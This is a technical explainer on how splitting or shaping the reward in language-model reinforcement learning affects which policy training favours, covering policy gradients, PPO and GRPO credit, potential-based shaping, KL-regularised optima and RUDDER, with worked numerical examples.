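# When reward redistribution using hindsight information changes the optimal policy in language model training

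## What does training on one score per response optimise?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores on its own behaviour. A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and in the most common kind of reinforcement learning for such models, it receives a single score once the response is complete. The score may come from a program that checks the final answer, or from a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate the text. Reward redistribution techniques split this score into rewards for the response's tokens or segments. Many of them use hindsight information, which is anything that depends on the response's later tokens or its outcome. A good split can speed up learning, but a split can also change which behaviour training favours. To tell whether it has, we need to know what the unsplit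 score trains the model to do.

### Writing as a chain of decisions

Researchers usually describe text generation as a Markov decision process, a formal model of step-by-step choice. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, set it up as follows. The state is the prefix, that is, the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. The action is the next token. Transitions are deterministic, since adding a given token to a given prefix always makes the same longer prefix; all the chance lies in which token comes next. Every token earns a reward of zero except the last, the marker that ends the response, and that one earns the score $R(x,y)$ of the whole completion $y$ to the prompt $x$. (Once a model calls tools or browses the web, the replies it gets add chance of their own.)

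The return is the sum of all rewards over one response, which here is just the score. The policy $\pi$ is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token after each prefix. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives the probability of the whole response, $\pi(y\mid x)$. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to maximise the expected return $J(\theta)$, which is the average score over the responses the policy would produce.

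### How a score becomes an update

Each update moves the parameters in a direction that raises $J$. For a single prompt, with $s_t$ standing for the prefix before token $y_t$, the derivation takes three lines:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\nabla J &= \sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\\
&= \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\\
&= \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\sum_t R(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\Big]
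\end{aligned}
$$

The first line holds because the score of a fixed response does not depend on the parameters. The second rewrites $\nabla\pi$ as $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, which turns the sum into an average we can estimate by sampling. The third holds because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. The result is the policy gradient. To estimate it, we sample a response, find for each token the direction in parameter space that would make the token more likely after its prefix, and multiply this direction by the token's credit. So far, every token's credit is the whole score.

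Trainers can alter the credit without altering the average update. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so

$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid s_t)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(v\mid s_t)=\nabla 1=0 .$$

This expression stays zero when multiplied by any number fixed before token $t$ is generated. This lets the trainer subtract a baseline, a reference value such as the average score on the prompt, from the credit to make the updates less noisy. The result is an advantage, which measures how much better a token or response did than the baseline. The exact advantage of a token is $Q(s,a)-V(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the expected return from prefix $s$ and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after token $a$ follows it. Nobody can compute $V$ exactly for a large model, so some methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate it.

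The other use is to remove earlier rewards from a token's credit. Suppose the tokens do carry separate rewards $r_1,\dots,r_T$ that add up to the return. Token 10's credit then includes $r_3$. But $r_3$ was already fixed when the model generated token 10, so on average it contributes nothing to token 10's update, and the trainer can drop it. The remaining credit, the sum of rewards from a token onward, is called the reward-to-go. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that dropping past rewards and subtracting a baseline both rely on the same zero average.

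Teachers often summarise this argument by saying that an action cannot influence the past. *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations* (Siboni, 2026) identifies the step this relies on. The earlier reward must be constant given everything that happened before token $t$, so that it can move outside the average over possible tokens. *Convergence Proof for Actor-Critic Methods Applied to PPO and RUDDER* (Holzleitner, Gruber et al., 2020), from the group behind the influential redistribution method RUDDER, explicitly assumes that a reward depends on the past and not on the future. This assumption holds automatically in ordinary environments.

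If a program reads the whole response before it sets $r_3$, then $r_3$ may vary with token 10, and dropping it from token 10's credit may remove part of the gradient. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, a supplement to its course on reinforcement learning, illustrates the underlying problem with a person who each morning either jogs or goes to work early, with equal probability. Among the days when the person went to work early, the share of jogging days is zero, not one half. Averages that condition on the future no longer use the policy's own probabilities, so the identity above no longer applies. Much of the argument over hindsight credit is about the assumption that earlier rewards don't depend on later tokens.

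When the whole score sits on the final token, the assumption is harmless because there are no earlier rewards to drop and the reward-to-go from every token equals the full score. Suppose instead that every token has an unobservable true reward that depends only on the token and its prefix, and that the score is the sum of these rewards. He, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* that giving every token the full score still produces the correct gradient on average. Under those conditions, finer credit can reduce noise, but the training target was already correct.

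### Credit in PPO and GRPO

Two algorithms dominate practice. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a critic alongside the model and usually computes credit by generalised advantage estimation. At each token it takes the reward plus the change in the critic's estimate,

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

with the estimate after the final token set to zero. The credit for token $t$ is $\delta_t+\lambda\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\delta_{t+2}+\cdots$ for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Take a response of three tokens with a score of 1, and let the critic's estimates before the three tokens be 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. With $\lambda=0$ the credits are 0, 0.4 and 0.1, so the second token, the one that lifted the estimate, gets most of the praise. With $\lambda=1$ the intermediate estimates cancel and each token gets the score minus the estimate at its own prefix: 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. He and colleagues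 put the usual setting at 0.9 to 0.95. Low values give steadier updates, but an inaccurate critic then biases them.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one response in four is correct, its advantage is about +1.73 and that of each of the others is about −0.58. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, whether it is part of a greeting or the decisive step. Strictly speaking, a baseline should not include the response's own score, as the group average does, but Han and Hu show that, before the division by the standard deviation, this only shrinks the update by a constant factor. Like PPO, GRPO also clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability, so that the token's advantage stops driving the update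 once the ratio has moved too far.

People want to improve on uniform credit because a single return is a noisy estimate of how good each action was, according to the course notes in Stanford's *Policy Gradients*, and the noise matters more in longer responses. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the problem, gives lengths from about 500 tokens for school-level arithmetic to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. Agents that work through many rounds of tool use produce much longer runs, which averaged about 64 rounds and 131,000 tokens in one set-up for repairing software. If such a run fails because of a bad tool call in the third round, dozens of sound steps afterwards receive the same penalty. Zhang calls the uniform advantage a crude approximation, though one that works for shorter responses.

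### Three things "the optimal policy" can mean

"Optimal policy" can mean any of three things in the claim that a way of assigning credit preserves the optimal policy. To distinguish them, suppose a prompt has three possible answers, each a single token. Answers A and B are correct and score 1, while C is wrong and scores 0. Before training, the model gives A a probability of 50%, B 20% and C 30%.

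| | A (score 1) | B (score 1) | C (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Return maximisers | any share | the rest | 0% |
| KL-regularised optimum, $\beta=0.5$ | 67.5% | 27.0% | 5.5% |
| End point of policy gradient, no penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| End point of GRPO, $\beta=0.5$, large groups | 70% | 28% | 2% |

If only the expected score counts, every policy that never answers C is optimal. Always answering A, always answering B and splitting evenly between them all give an expected return of 1. More generally, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that when responses are scored right or wrong, any policy with all its probability on correct responses maximises the return. "The optimal policy" is therefore a set of policies. Potential-based shaping, the classical technique of adding to each reward the change in a number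 attached to the state, comes with a guarantee about this set.

Many training runs subtract a KL penalty from the expected score. The penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ times the KL divergence

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Without a penalty, according to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), training can collapse onto a narrow range of high-scoring responses that exploit the reward model's errors. Some recent work leaves it out all the same; *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) sets $\beta$ to zero.

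With the penalty in place there is exactly one best policy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An appendix to *EXACT* (2026) derives the formula by setting the derivative of the penalised objective to zero, and gets uniqueness from strict concavity: the objective curves downward in every direction, so it has a single peak. In the example, with the starting policy as reference and $\beta=0.5$, each correct answer's probability grows by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, before rescaling. C keeps 5.5%, and A stays two and a half times as likely as B. A smaller $\beta$ pushes C towards zero without touching that ratio, so the optimum approaches 71.4% for A and 28.6% for B, one particular member of the set of return maximisers. This optimum is also the more sensitive of the two to changes in the scores.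 Raising A's score to 2 and leaving B's at 1 would alter the set of maximisers, but raising C's from 0 to 0.5 would not, and the KL-regularised optimum would shift in both cases.

Both of these objects depend only on an objective. A training end point also depends on the updates: it is a policy at which the expected update is zero and to which nearby policies return. Suppose the model has one adjustable number, a logit, for each answer, with larger logits meaning higher probabilities, and training follows the expected policy gradient in very small steps without a penalty. A's logit then rises at a rate $p_A p_C$ and B's at $p_B p_C$. Although the scores are equal, A's logit initially rises two and a half times as fast because A is likelier and so comes up more often. The quantity $e^{-z_B}-e^{-z_A}$, where $z$ denotes the logits, stays constant during training, so the path can be traced exactly.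 It passes through 90% for A, 9% for B and 1% for C, and A's probability tends to 100%. A mixture of A and B maximises return and has an expected update of zero, but a nearby policy that still gives C a small probability does not return to it, because training further favours the likelier correct answer.

Lochab and colleagues derive the same drift for GRPO, with the expected gap between the log-probabilities of two correct responses growing at each step in proportion to the difference in their probabilities. When they ran GRPO on a toy model with three correct outputs among many wrong ones, the correct output that started with the highest probability absorbed the probability of the others. When the correct outputs started with equal probability, random variation in sampling determined which one did so. In practice, with $K$ samples per update, a correct response whose probability is far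 below $1/K$ is almost never sampled, so it has almost no chance to recover. Theoretical guarantees are weaker for full-sized networks, where all prompts share the same parameters. Holzleitner and colleagues prove that a version of PPO converges under smoothness and step-size conditions, but they state that convergence does not imply an optimal policy.

A KL penalty holds training closer to where it began. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that diversity keeps falling without one, and that with one the stable point stays near the base model, at some cost in training accuracy. But the place where a penalised run settles need not be the KL-regularised optimum. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out the policies at which GRPO's expected update vanishes, leaving clipping aside, and find that they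 do not follow the exponential formula. One cause is the division by the standard deviation. The other is GRPO's estimate of the penalty, whose gradient at such a policy matches that of the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's responses instead of the trained model's. For large groups the condition becomes

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{1-A(y)/\beta},$$

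where $A(y)$ is the normalised advantage of response $y$ under $\pi$ itself. In the three-answer example with $\beta=0.5$ this puts A at 70%, B at 28% and C at 2%, where the KL-regularised optimum left C with 5.5%. If GRPO used the ordinary KL divergence and skipped the division, Vojnovic and Yun show, the exponential formula would hold again.

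## Which changes to the reward leave the best policy unchanged?

Researchers were adding rewards for partial progress long before they trained language models this way. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles near its starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates the problem with a numerical example. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step towards the goal gives a bonus of 3. A step forward then nets +2 and a step back −1, so the cyclist gains 1 from each round trip and can repeat it forever. Subtracting 3 for each step back fixes this, because a round trip then loses 2 and the goal is again worth reaching.

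### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this cure into a general rule. Assign a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state. Potential-based shaping adds the following bonus to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the number between 0 and 1 by which the learner multiplies a reward for each step of delay. Under two conditions discussed below, the bonus leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for any potential, even a badly chosen one.

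The proof adds up the bonuses along a single run through the states $s_0,s_1,\dots,s_N$. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the version for runs that end:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The potential of each intermediate state is added when the learner arrives and subtracted when it leaves. Both terms carry the same power of $\gamma$, so they cancel. The starting term $\Phi(s_0)$ does not depend on the learner's actions. If the end term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ is zero, every policy's expected return drops by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change and near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

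Starting the same sum from a later state gives $Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$ and $V'(s)=V(s)-\Phi(s)$, where the primes mark values under the shaped reward, so the advantage $Q-V$ does not change. For a language model with $\gamma=1$ and a score $R$ at the end, the shaped reward-to-go from token $t$ is $R-\Phi(s_t)$. Because $s_t$ is fixed before the model chooses the token, the potential acts as a baseline and leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged for any policy.

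PPO already does something very similar, since its $\delta_t$ is the reward shaped with the critic's estimate as the potential. Klassen points out that the true optimal value would be the ideal potential, because every state would then have an optimal shaped value of zero and the learner would not have to work out long-term consequences.

### Bonuses that are not differences of potentials

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. For any bonus that is not potential-based, there is at least one choice of transition probabilities and original rewards for which the bonus changes which policy is optimal. For many other choices, the same bonus may do no harm. In the earlier example, the correct answers A and B score 1 and the wrong answer C scores 0. A and B remain the best answers if C gets a bonus of 0.3. If C had scored 0.8, the same bonus would have made it the best answer.

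The converse is therefore a reason for caution when designers do not know the process they are shaping. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) similarly describes potential shaping as what one can add to any reward without changing the optimal policies under arbitrary transitions. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, the original proof of the converse relies on a strong assumption about the possible transitions, and Jenner and colleagues obtain a similar result from weaker assumptions.

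Bonuses that aren't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy can still work very well. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had a language model write reward code for agents in small grid puzzles, without requiring the bonuses to come from a potential. In a puzzle about fetching a key and opening a door, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without shaping and 97.6% of the time after the model revised its code in response to diagnostics. In a simpler puzzle about avoiding lava, the model's first attempt was associated with a fall in success from 64.4% to 38.2%, though results varied widely between runs. We can't tell from a success rate after a fixed amount of training whether such a bonus changed the optimal policy or only slowed learning.

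### The discount and the final state

The first condition is that the discount in the bonus must equal the learner's own, as Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, state explicitly. Suppose a designer pays the plain difference $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to a learner that discounts by $\gamma$. In a run without end, the bonuses then add up to

$$-\Phi(s_0)+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi(s_t).$$

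The sum on the right rewards the learner for every step it spends in a state of high potential. Language model trainers usually set $\gamma=1$, but generalised advantage estimation still creates the same mismatch in PPO. It shapes the reward with the critic's estimates at a discount of 1, then sums the shaped rewards, weighted by powers of $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the later estimates no longer cancel, and the formula above gives the remainder, with $\lambda$ in place of $\gamma$ and the critic in place of $\Phi$. This remainder is harmless on average if the critic is exact, but otherwise it causes the bias at low values of $\lambda$.

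The second condition concerns the end of the run, and Grześ gives a small example of what happens without it. From one state, a learner can move to either of two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped rewards are $1000\gamma$ and $100+10\gamma$, so for any discount factor above 10/99, or about 0.1, the learner chooses the final state with a reward of 0. The bonus has the form that the theorem requires, but it still changes the learner's choice because the end term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ depends on where the learner ends up, and therefore on its actions.

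Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero wherever a run stops, including runs that a time limit cuts short. Ng and colleagues had dealt only with shaping rewards inside the goal states, which is not enough because the goal's potential already enters the bonus for the step that leads there. Grześ had earlier proposed cancelling the bonus on the last step, but this fails too, because the states just before the goals can also differ in potential. Strictly, the end term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ only has to be the same for every run from a given start. Without discounting, any potential shared by all the endings achieves this, but with $\gamma$ below 1, a shared potential other than zero makes the term depend on the length of the run, which the learner can influence.

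When both conditions hold, poor guidance slows learning but does not change the optimal policy. Müller and Kudenko (2026) use this in simulated robot tasks in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. A small vision-language model compares pairs of images and judges which is closer to the goal, and a network learns a potential from these judgements. The researchers set the potential of every final state to zero, so wrong labels do not change the optimal policies. This allowed them to use a small model even though it makes more mistakes.

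### What the theorem means for text

In a maze, many routes lead to the same square, so the sum of the bonuses for each step usually depends on the route. When it does, the bonuses cannot be written as differences of potentials. Text from a language model is different because the state is the whole prefix, and there is only one way to produce a given prefix token by token, so prefixes form a tree.

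Take any bonus $b$ for a token that depends only on the prefix before it and on the token itself, and hence only on the new prefix $s_{t+1}$. Give the bare prompt a potential of zero and let the potential grow by each bonus along the way:

$$\Phi(s_{t+1})=\Phi(s_t)+b(s_{t+1}).$$

Each prefix has a single predecessor, so this defines $\Phi$ consistently for every prefix, and $b$ is a difference of potentials by construction. Every such bonus on text therefore has the form that Ng and colleagues require, but that form alone doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Whether it does depends on the potential of the completion, which is the total bonus that the response has collected.

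A bonus of 0.1 per token changes the best policy because its potential, 0.1 times the length of the response so far, differs between endings. A correct response of 20 tokens gets 1 for its answer and 2 for its length, a total of 3. A wrong response of 40 tokens gets 4, and a correct one of 60 tokens gets 7, so the best policy is now to write as much as possible. To satisfy the terminal condition, the trainer would have to take back all the bonuses on the last token. The final token of the 20-token response would carry −1.9 to cancel the 19 bonuses before it. A milestone bonus, such as 0.2 the first time the model checks its work, also violates the terminal condition. A response can collect it only once, but any response that contains a check gets 0.2 more from the bonus than one that does not.

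The converse also holds for text. A bonus leaves the best policy unchanged for every possible way of scoring responses only if all completions of a prompt receive the same total bonus. Suppose instead that two completions of a prompt receive different totals, that the one with the smaller total scores higher by half the difference, and that all other completions score far below both. The completion with the smaller total is then the best response without the bonuses but the second best with them.

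This criterion helps to judge a method that Kwon, Ko and colleagues propose in *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They train small models with a variant of direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the response people preferred relative to the other. Their variant adds a bonus for each token, equal to the change in a value $V_\phi$ computed from a larger teacher model. Citing the theorem of Ng and colleagues, they argue that this bonus preserves the optimal policy, but that using the teacher's log-probability for each token as the bonus would not, because that log-probability depends on the action.

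This contrast disappears on a tree, where the log-probability of a token is also a difference of potentials, namely the log-probability of the whole prefix after the token minus that of the prefix before it. Both bonuses change the optimum unless their totals are the same for every finished response. Kwon and colleagues keep the teacher's value for the finished response instead of setting it to zero. In their training loss, the value of the prompt cancels between the two responses, so the teacher contributes only a multiple of the difference between its values for the two finished responses. Setting these values to zero would have removed the teacher from the loss. They report better results across several benchmarks for students of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Any contribution the teacher made to these results came from changing the objective, which may well be desirable but is not an invariant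 change to the reward.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

Under a KL penalty, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose shaping adds a term $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt. Then

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(R(x,y)+c(x))/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{(R(x,y')+c(x))/\beta}}
=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y')/\beta}},$$

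because the factor $e^{c(x)/\beta}$ appears in every term and cancels. Potential-based shaping with a zero potential at the end adds $-\Phi(x)$ to every completion of the prompt $x$, so it leaves the KL-regularised optimum unchanged as well.

Any other total bonus changes this optimum. If two completions receive bonuses that differ by $d$, the ratio of their probabilities changes by a factor of $e^{d/\beta}$, whatever their scores. With $\beta=0.5$, the bonus of 0.3 for the wrong answer C, which left the set of return maximisers unchanged, raises C's probability under the KL-regularised optimum from 5.5% to 9.6%. The bonus of 0.1 per token has a much larger effect. If two correct responses of 60 and 20 tokens are equally likely under the reference model, the bonus makes the longer one $e^8$, or about 3,000, times as likely as the shorter one.

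### Potentials that change during training

A designer rarely knows a good potential in advance, so it is natural to learn one and improve it as training goes on. Devlin and Kudenko prove that this is safe if the bonus uses the potential of each state as it stood when the learner was there:

$$F=\gamma\,\Phi(s',t')-\Phi(s,t),$$

where $t$ and $t'$ are the times at which the learner arrives at $s$ and $s'$. The number added on arrival is the same as the number subtracted on departure, so the sum still telescopes, and only the starting potential $\Phi(s_0,t_0)$ remains. People had assumed that the potential must settle before the learner can. Devlin and Kudenko showed otherwise, and to demonstrate the point they gave agents random potentials that never settled. Their proof covers runs without end, so tasks that finish still need the terminal condition.

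The cancellation can fail when a trainer reuses stored experience after the potential has changed. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) distinguishes two cases. If the trainer updates the potential on arrival but keeps the old value for the potential on departure, the terms no longer match and the proof fails. If the trainer recomputes both with the current potential, as Müller and Kudenko do, each round of training is an ordinary case of fixed shaping, but the learner's problem changes slightly from round to round.

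Potentials that use hindsight information can change how responses compare in total reward. Suppose a program assigns potentials after reading the whole response $y$, and let $\Phi_y(s)$ be the potential it gives to prefix $s$. Within one response the terms still cancel, leaving $\Phi_y(s_T)-\Phi_y(s_0)$, where $s_T$ is the completion, but the starting potential can now vary between responses. If the program gives the prompt a potential of 0.5 when the response contains a table and 0 otherwise, every response with a table loses half a point, even if all final potentials are zero. Fixing the potential at both ends restores the totals. Even then, $\Phi_y(s_t)$ may depend on token $t$ and on what follows it, so it is no longer a valid baseline in that token's reward-to-go.

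### Potentials that depend on the action

Advice often concerns actions: turn left here, check the units there. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore extended potentials to pairs of a state and an action. In their look-ahead advice the bonus is

$$F(s,a,s',a')=\gamma\,\Phi(s',a')-\Phi(s,a).$$

The sum still telescopes, but starting from action $a$ in state $s$ it leaves $-\Phi(s,a)$, which depends on the action the learner is evaluating. Suppose two actions are worth 1.0 and 0.8, and the adviser correctly favours the better one, giving it a potential of 0.5 and the other 0. The shaped values are then 0.5 and 0.8, so the learner picks the wrong action. Look-ahead advice must therefore also change how the learner acts, so that it chooses the action with the highest $Q'(s,a)+\Phi(s,a)$.

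A language model trained by policy gradient has no such step, since it samples tokens directly from its own probabilities. A prefix together with its next token is the next prefix, so $\Phi(s_t,y_t)$ is an ordinary potential of $s_{t+1}$, and the bonus for token $t$ is the change in potential caused by token $t+1$. Look-ahead advice therefore gives each bonus one token early. The reward-to-go for token $t$ leaves out that token's own effect on the potential, because that effect is counted in the previous token's reward. This is a small case of a reward that depends on the future, and an off-by-one error in the code for ordinary shaping would produce it too.

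In 2015 Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues tried to go further, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. They wanted to let an expert specify any bonus $R^\dagger$ at all and convert it automatically into potentials. Their method learns a second value function, $\Phi$, from the negative of the expert's bonus. Once $\Phi$ is accurate, it satisfies $\Phi(s,a)=-R^\dagger(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s',a')]$. Rearranged, this reads

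$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s',a')]-\Phi(s,a)=R^\dagger(s,a),$$

so the shaping bonus equals the expert's bonus on average. They concluded that if $\Phi$ starts at zero, the learner needs no correction when it chooses actions. In a grid of 20 by 20 squares, with a bonus for moving right or down towards the goal, their agent learned faster than one without advice. An agent that received the same bonus directly became trapped collecting it.

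Even without testing, we have reason to doubt the conclusion. If the bonus equals $R^\dagger$ on average, a learner that maximises the shaped reward is maximising the original reward plus $R^\dagger$. The expert could have chosen $R^\dagger$ to favour any behaviour. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) showed that the term left over from the telescoping sum is the potential at the moment of the decision, $\Phi_t(s,a)$. Harutyunyan and colleagues had mistakenly used the initial potential, $\Phi_0(s,a)$, which is correct only for the very first action.

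Behboudian and colleagues then built a counterexample, a 2-by-2 grid in which reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and a bad adviser adds a reward of 1 for each move away from it. Over 50 runs, the method failed to converge to the optimal policy, and more exploration did not help. The original experiments could not have revealed this problem because they used only helpful advice. Adding $\Phi_t(s,a)$ back when choosing actions restored the optimal policy. But with a good adviser, the corrected method learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. The potential kept falling during training, and the correction used its latest values, which made the agent less likely to choose the recommended moves. The team's final method leaves the reward unchanged and uses advice only to influence the choice of actions, with a weight that declines to zero. In their tests, this sped up learning when the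 advice was good and still reached the optimal policy when it was bad.

### Speed and training end points

The shaping theorem does not guarantee faster learning. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) studied Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated values for every action in every state. A learner with a fixed shaping potential makes exactly the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial values for each state $s$ are higher by $\Phi(s)$. In this setting, shaping is equivalent to choosing different initial estimates, and a poor choice can make learning much slower. Wiewiora cites earlier results that a learner whose initial values are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal, while high initial values keep this time polynomial in deterministic environments. Devlin and Kudenko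 show that the equivalence fails once the potential changes over time.

With neural networks, details that the theory treats as irrelevant affect learning. Bahrpeyma describes experiments in which adding a constant to the potential measurably improved learning, although in theory this shifts every return equally. Müller and Kudenko keep their potential below 0.9 when the reward for reaching the goal is 1. The potential drops to zero at the end, so a larger one could make the reward for the final, successful step negative.

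For language models, the strongest result is that shaping leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged for every policy. If training followed that gradient exactly, it would take the same path with or without shaping. Actual training uses a limited number of samples and an imperfect critic, so shaping can change the result. In the extreme case of PPO with $\lambda=0$ and a critic that still outputs zero everywhere, the credit for each token before the last is just the change in potential it causes, so the model learns to raise the potential immediately, regardless of what follows. A critic that has learned the shaped values removes this error, but by then the model may be producing some correct response too rarely to recover it.

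## Is it enough that the token rewards add up to the original score?

Potential-based shaping leaves the score on the last token and adds bonuses along the way. A trainer can also split the score itself among the tokens, as long as the shares of a response add up to its score. The same policies then maximise return, and the KL-regularised optimum does not change. Training may still not reach these optima, because the usual updates do not credit each token with the whole sum.

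### Why equal totals preserve the best policy

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) developed the theory of such splits for tasks in which the reward arrives long after the actions that earned it. In a Markov decision process, the reward for a step depends only on the current state and action. *RUDDER* defines sequence-Markov decision processes, in which states still follow one another by the usual rules but a reward may depend on the whole sequence, so the reward for token 3 may depend on token 30.

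Two such processes are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. They are strictly return-equivalent if every run also has the same expected total reward in both. For text the two conditions are equivalent, because for any response $y$ there is a policy that always writes $y$, and its expected return is the total reward for $y$.

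Theorem 1 of *RUDDER* states that redistributing the reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The proof is short. The probability of a response depends on the policy and not on the rewards, so if the token rewards $r_t(y)$ of each response add up to its score, then

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\sum_t r_t(y)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)$$

for every policy $\pi$. A policy that maximises one side also maximises the other. The proof makes no assumption about when a program computed $r_t$ or what it read beforehand, so the theorem covers splits that use hindsight information.

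The argument extends to the KL-regularised optimum. The penalty depends only on the policy, so splitting the score leaves each policy's penalised objective unchanged too. Arjona-Medina and colleagues add that the optimal policies also stay the same whenever the new expected return is a strictly increasing function of the old one. This looser condition is not enough to preserve the KL-regularised optimum. Doubling every score, for example, meets the condition but has the same effect on that optimum as halving $\beta$.

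### The ideal split

Many ways of splitting the score satisfy Theorem 1, including putting all of it on the first token. Arjona-Medina and colleagues look for the split that makes learning easiest. They want the expected sum of future rewards to be zero after every action, so that the learner can judge an action by its immediate reward alone. They give the example of a watchmaker deciding whether repairing a certain brand of watch is profitable. The repair costs money now and the delivery costs money later. If the watchmaker knows the brand's average delivery cost and adds it to the repair cost immediately, the expected future cost is zero, and averaging the immediate costs is enough to decide.

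Theorem 2 identifies the split that achieves this for a given policy. On average, each token must receive the difference between two successive Q-values,

$$r_t=Q(s_t,y_t)-Q(s_{t-1},y_{t-1}),$$

and the first token must receive $Q(s_1,y_1)$.

These differences make the expected future rewards zero after every token. The original process gives no reward before the end, so $Q(s_{t-1},y_{t-1})$ is the average of $Q(s_t,v)$ over the possible next tokens $v$. The next difference is therefore zero on average, and so is every later one. Conversely, if the expected future rewards are zero after every token, then the expected total given the response up to token $t$ is $r_1+\dots+r_t$. Since the split preserves totals, this sum must equal $Q(s_t,y_t)$. Subtracting the same equation for token $t-1$ gives $r_t = Q(s_t,y_t) - Q(s_{t-1},y_{t-1})$.

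In text, a prefix together with its next token is the next prefix, so $Q(s_{t-1},y_{t-1})$ equals $V(s_t)$, and the ideal reward is $Q(s_t,y_t)-V(s_t)$, the exact advantage of the token. The first token's reward also includes the expected score of the prompt. If the score is 1 for success and 0 for failure, each later reward is the change in the probability of success. In the earlier example with three tokens, the critic's estimates before the tokens were 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, and the response succeeded. If those estimates were exact, the ideal rewards would be 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. These are PPO's credits at $\lambda=0$ with the prompt's 0.5 added to the first.

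The ideal split is specific to one policy. As the model improves, its chance of success from a given prefix changes, so the ideal rewards change too. The optimal policies stay the same because each response's token rewards still add up to its original score.

### How RUDDER estimates the split

The exact Q-values are unknown, so RUDDER learns to approximate their differences. It uses an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps. The LSTM is trained on finished runs to predict, at every step, the return of the whole run. The reward for a step is the change in this prediction. If the last prediction differs from the actual return, an extra reward at the end makes up the difference, so the rewards still add up to the actual return.

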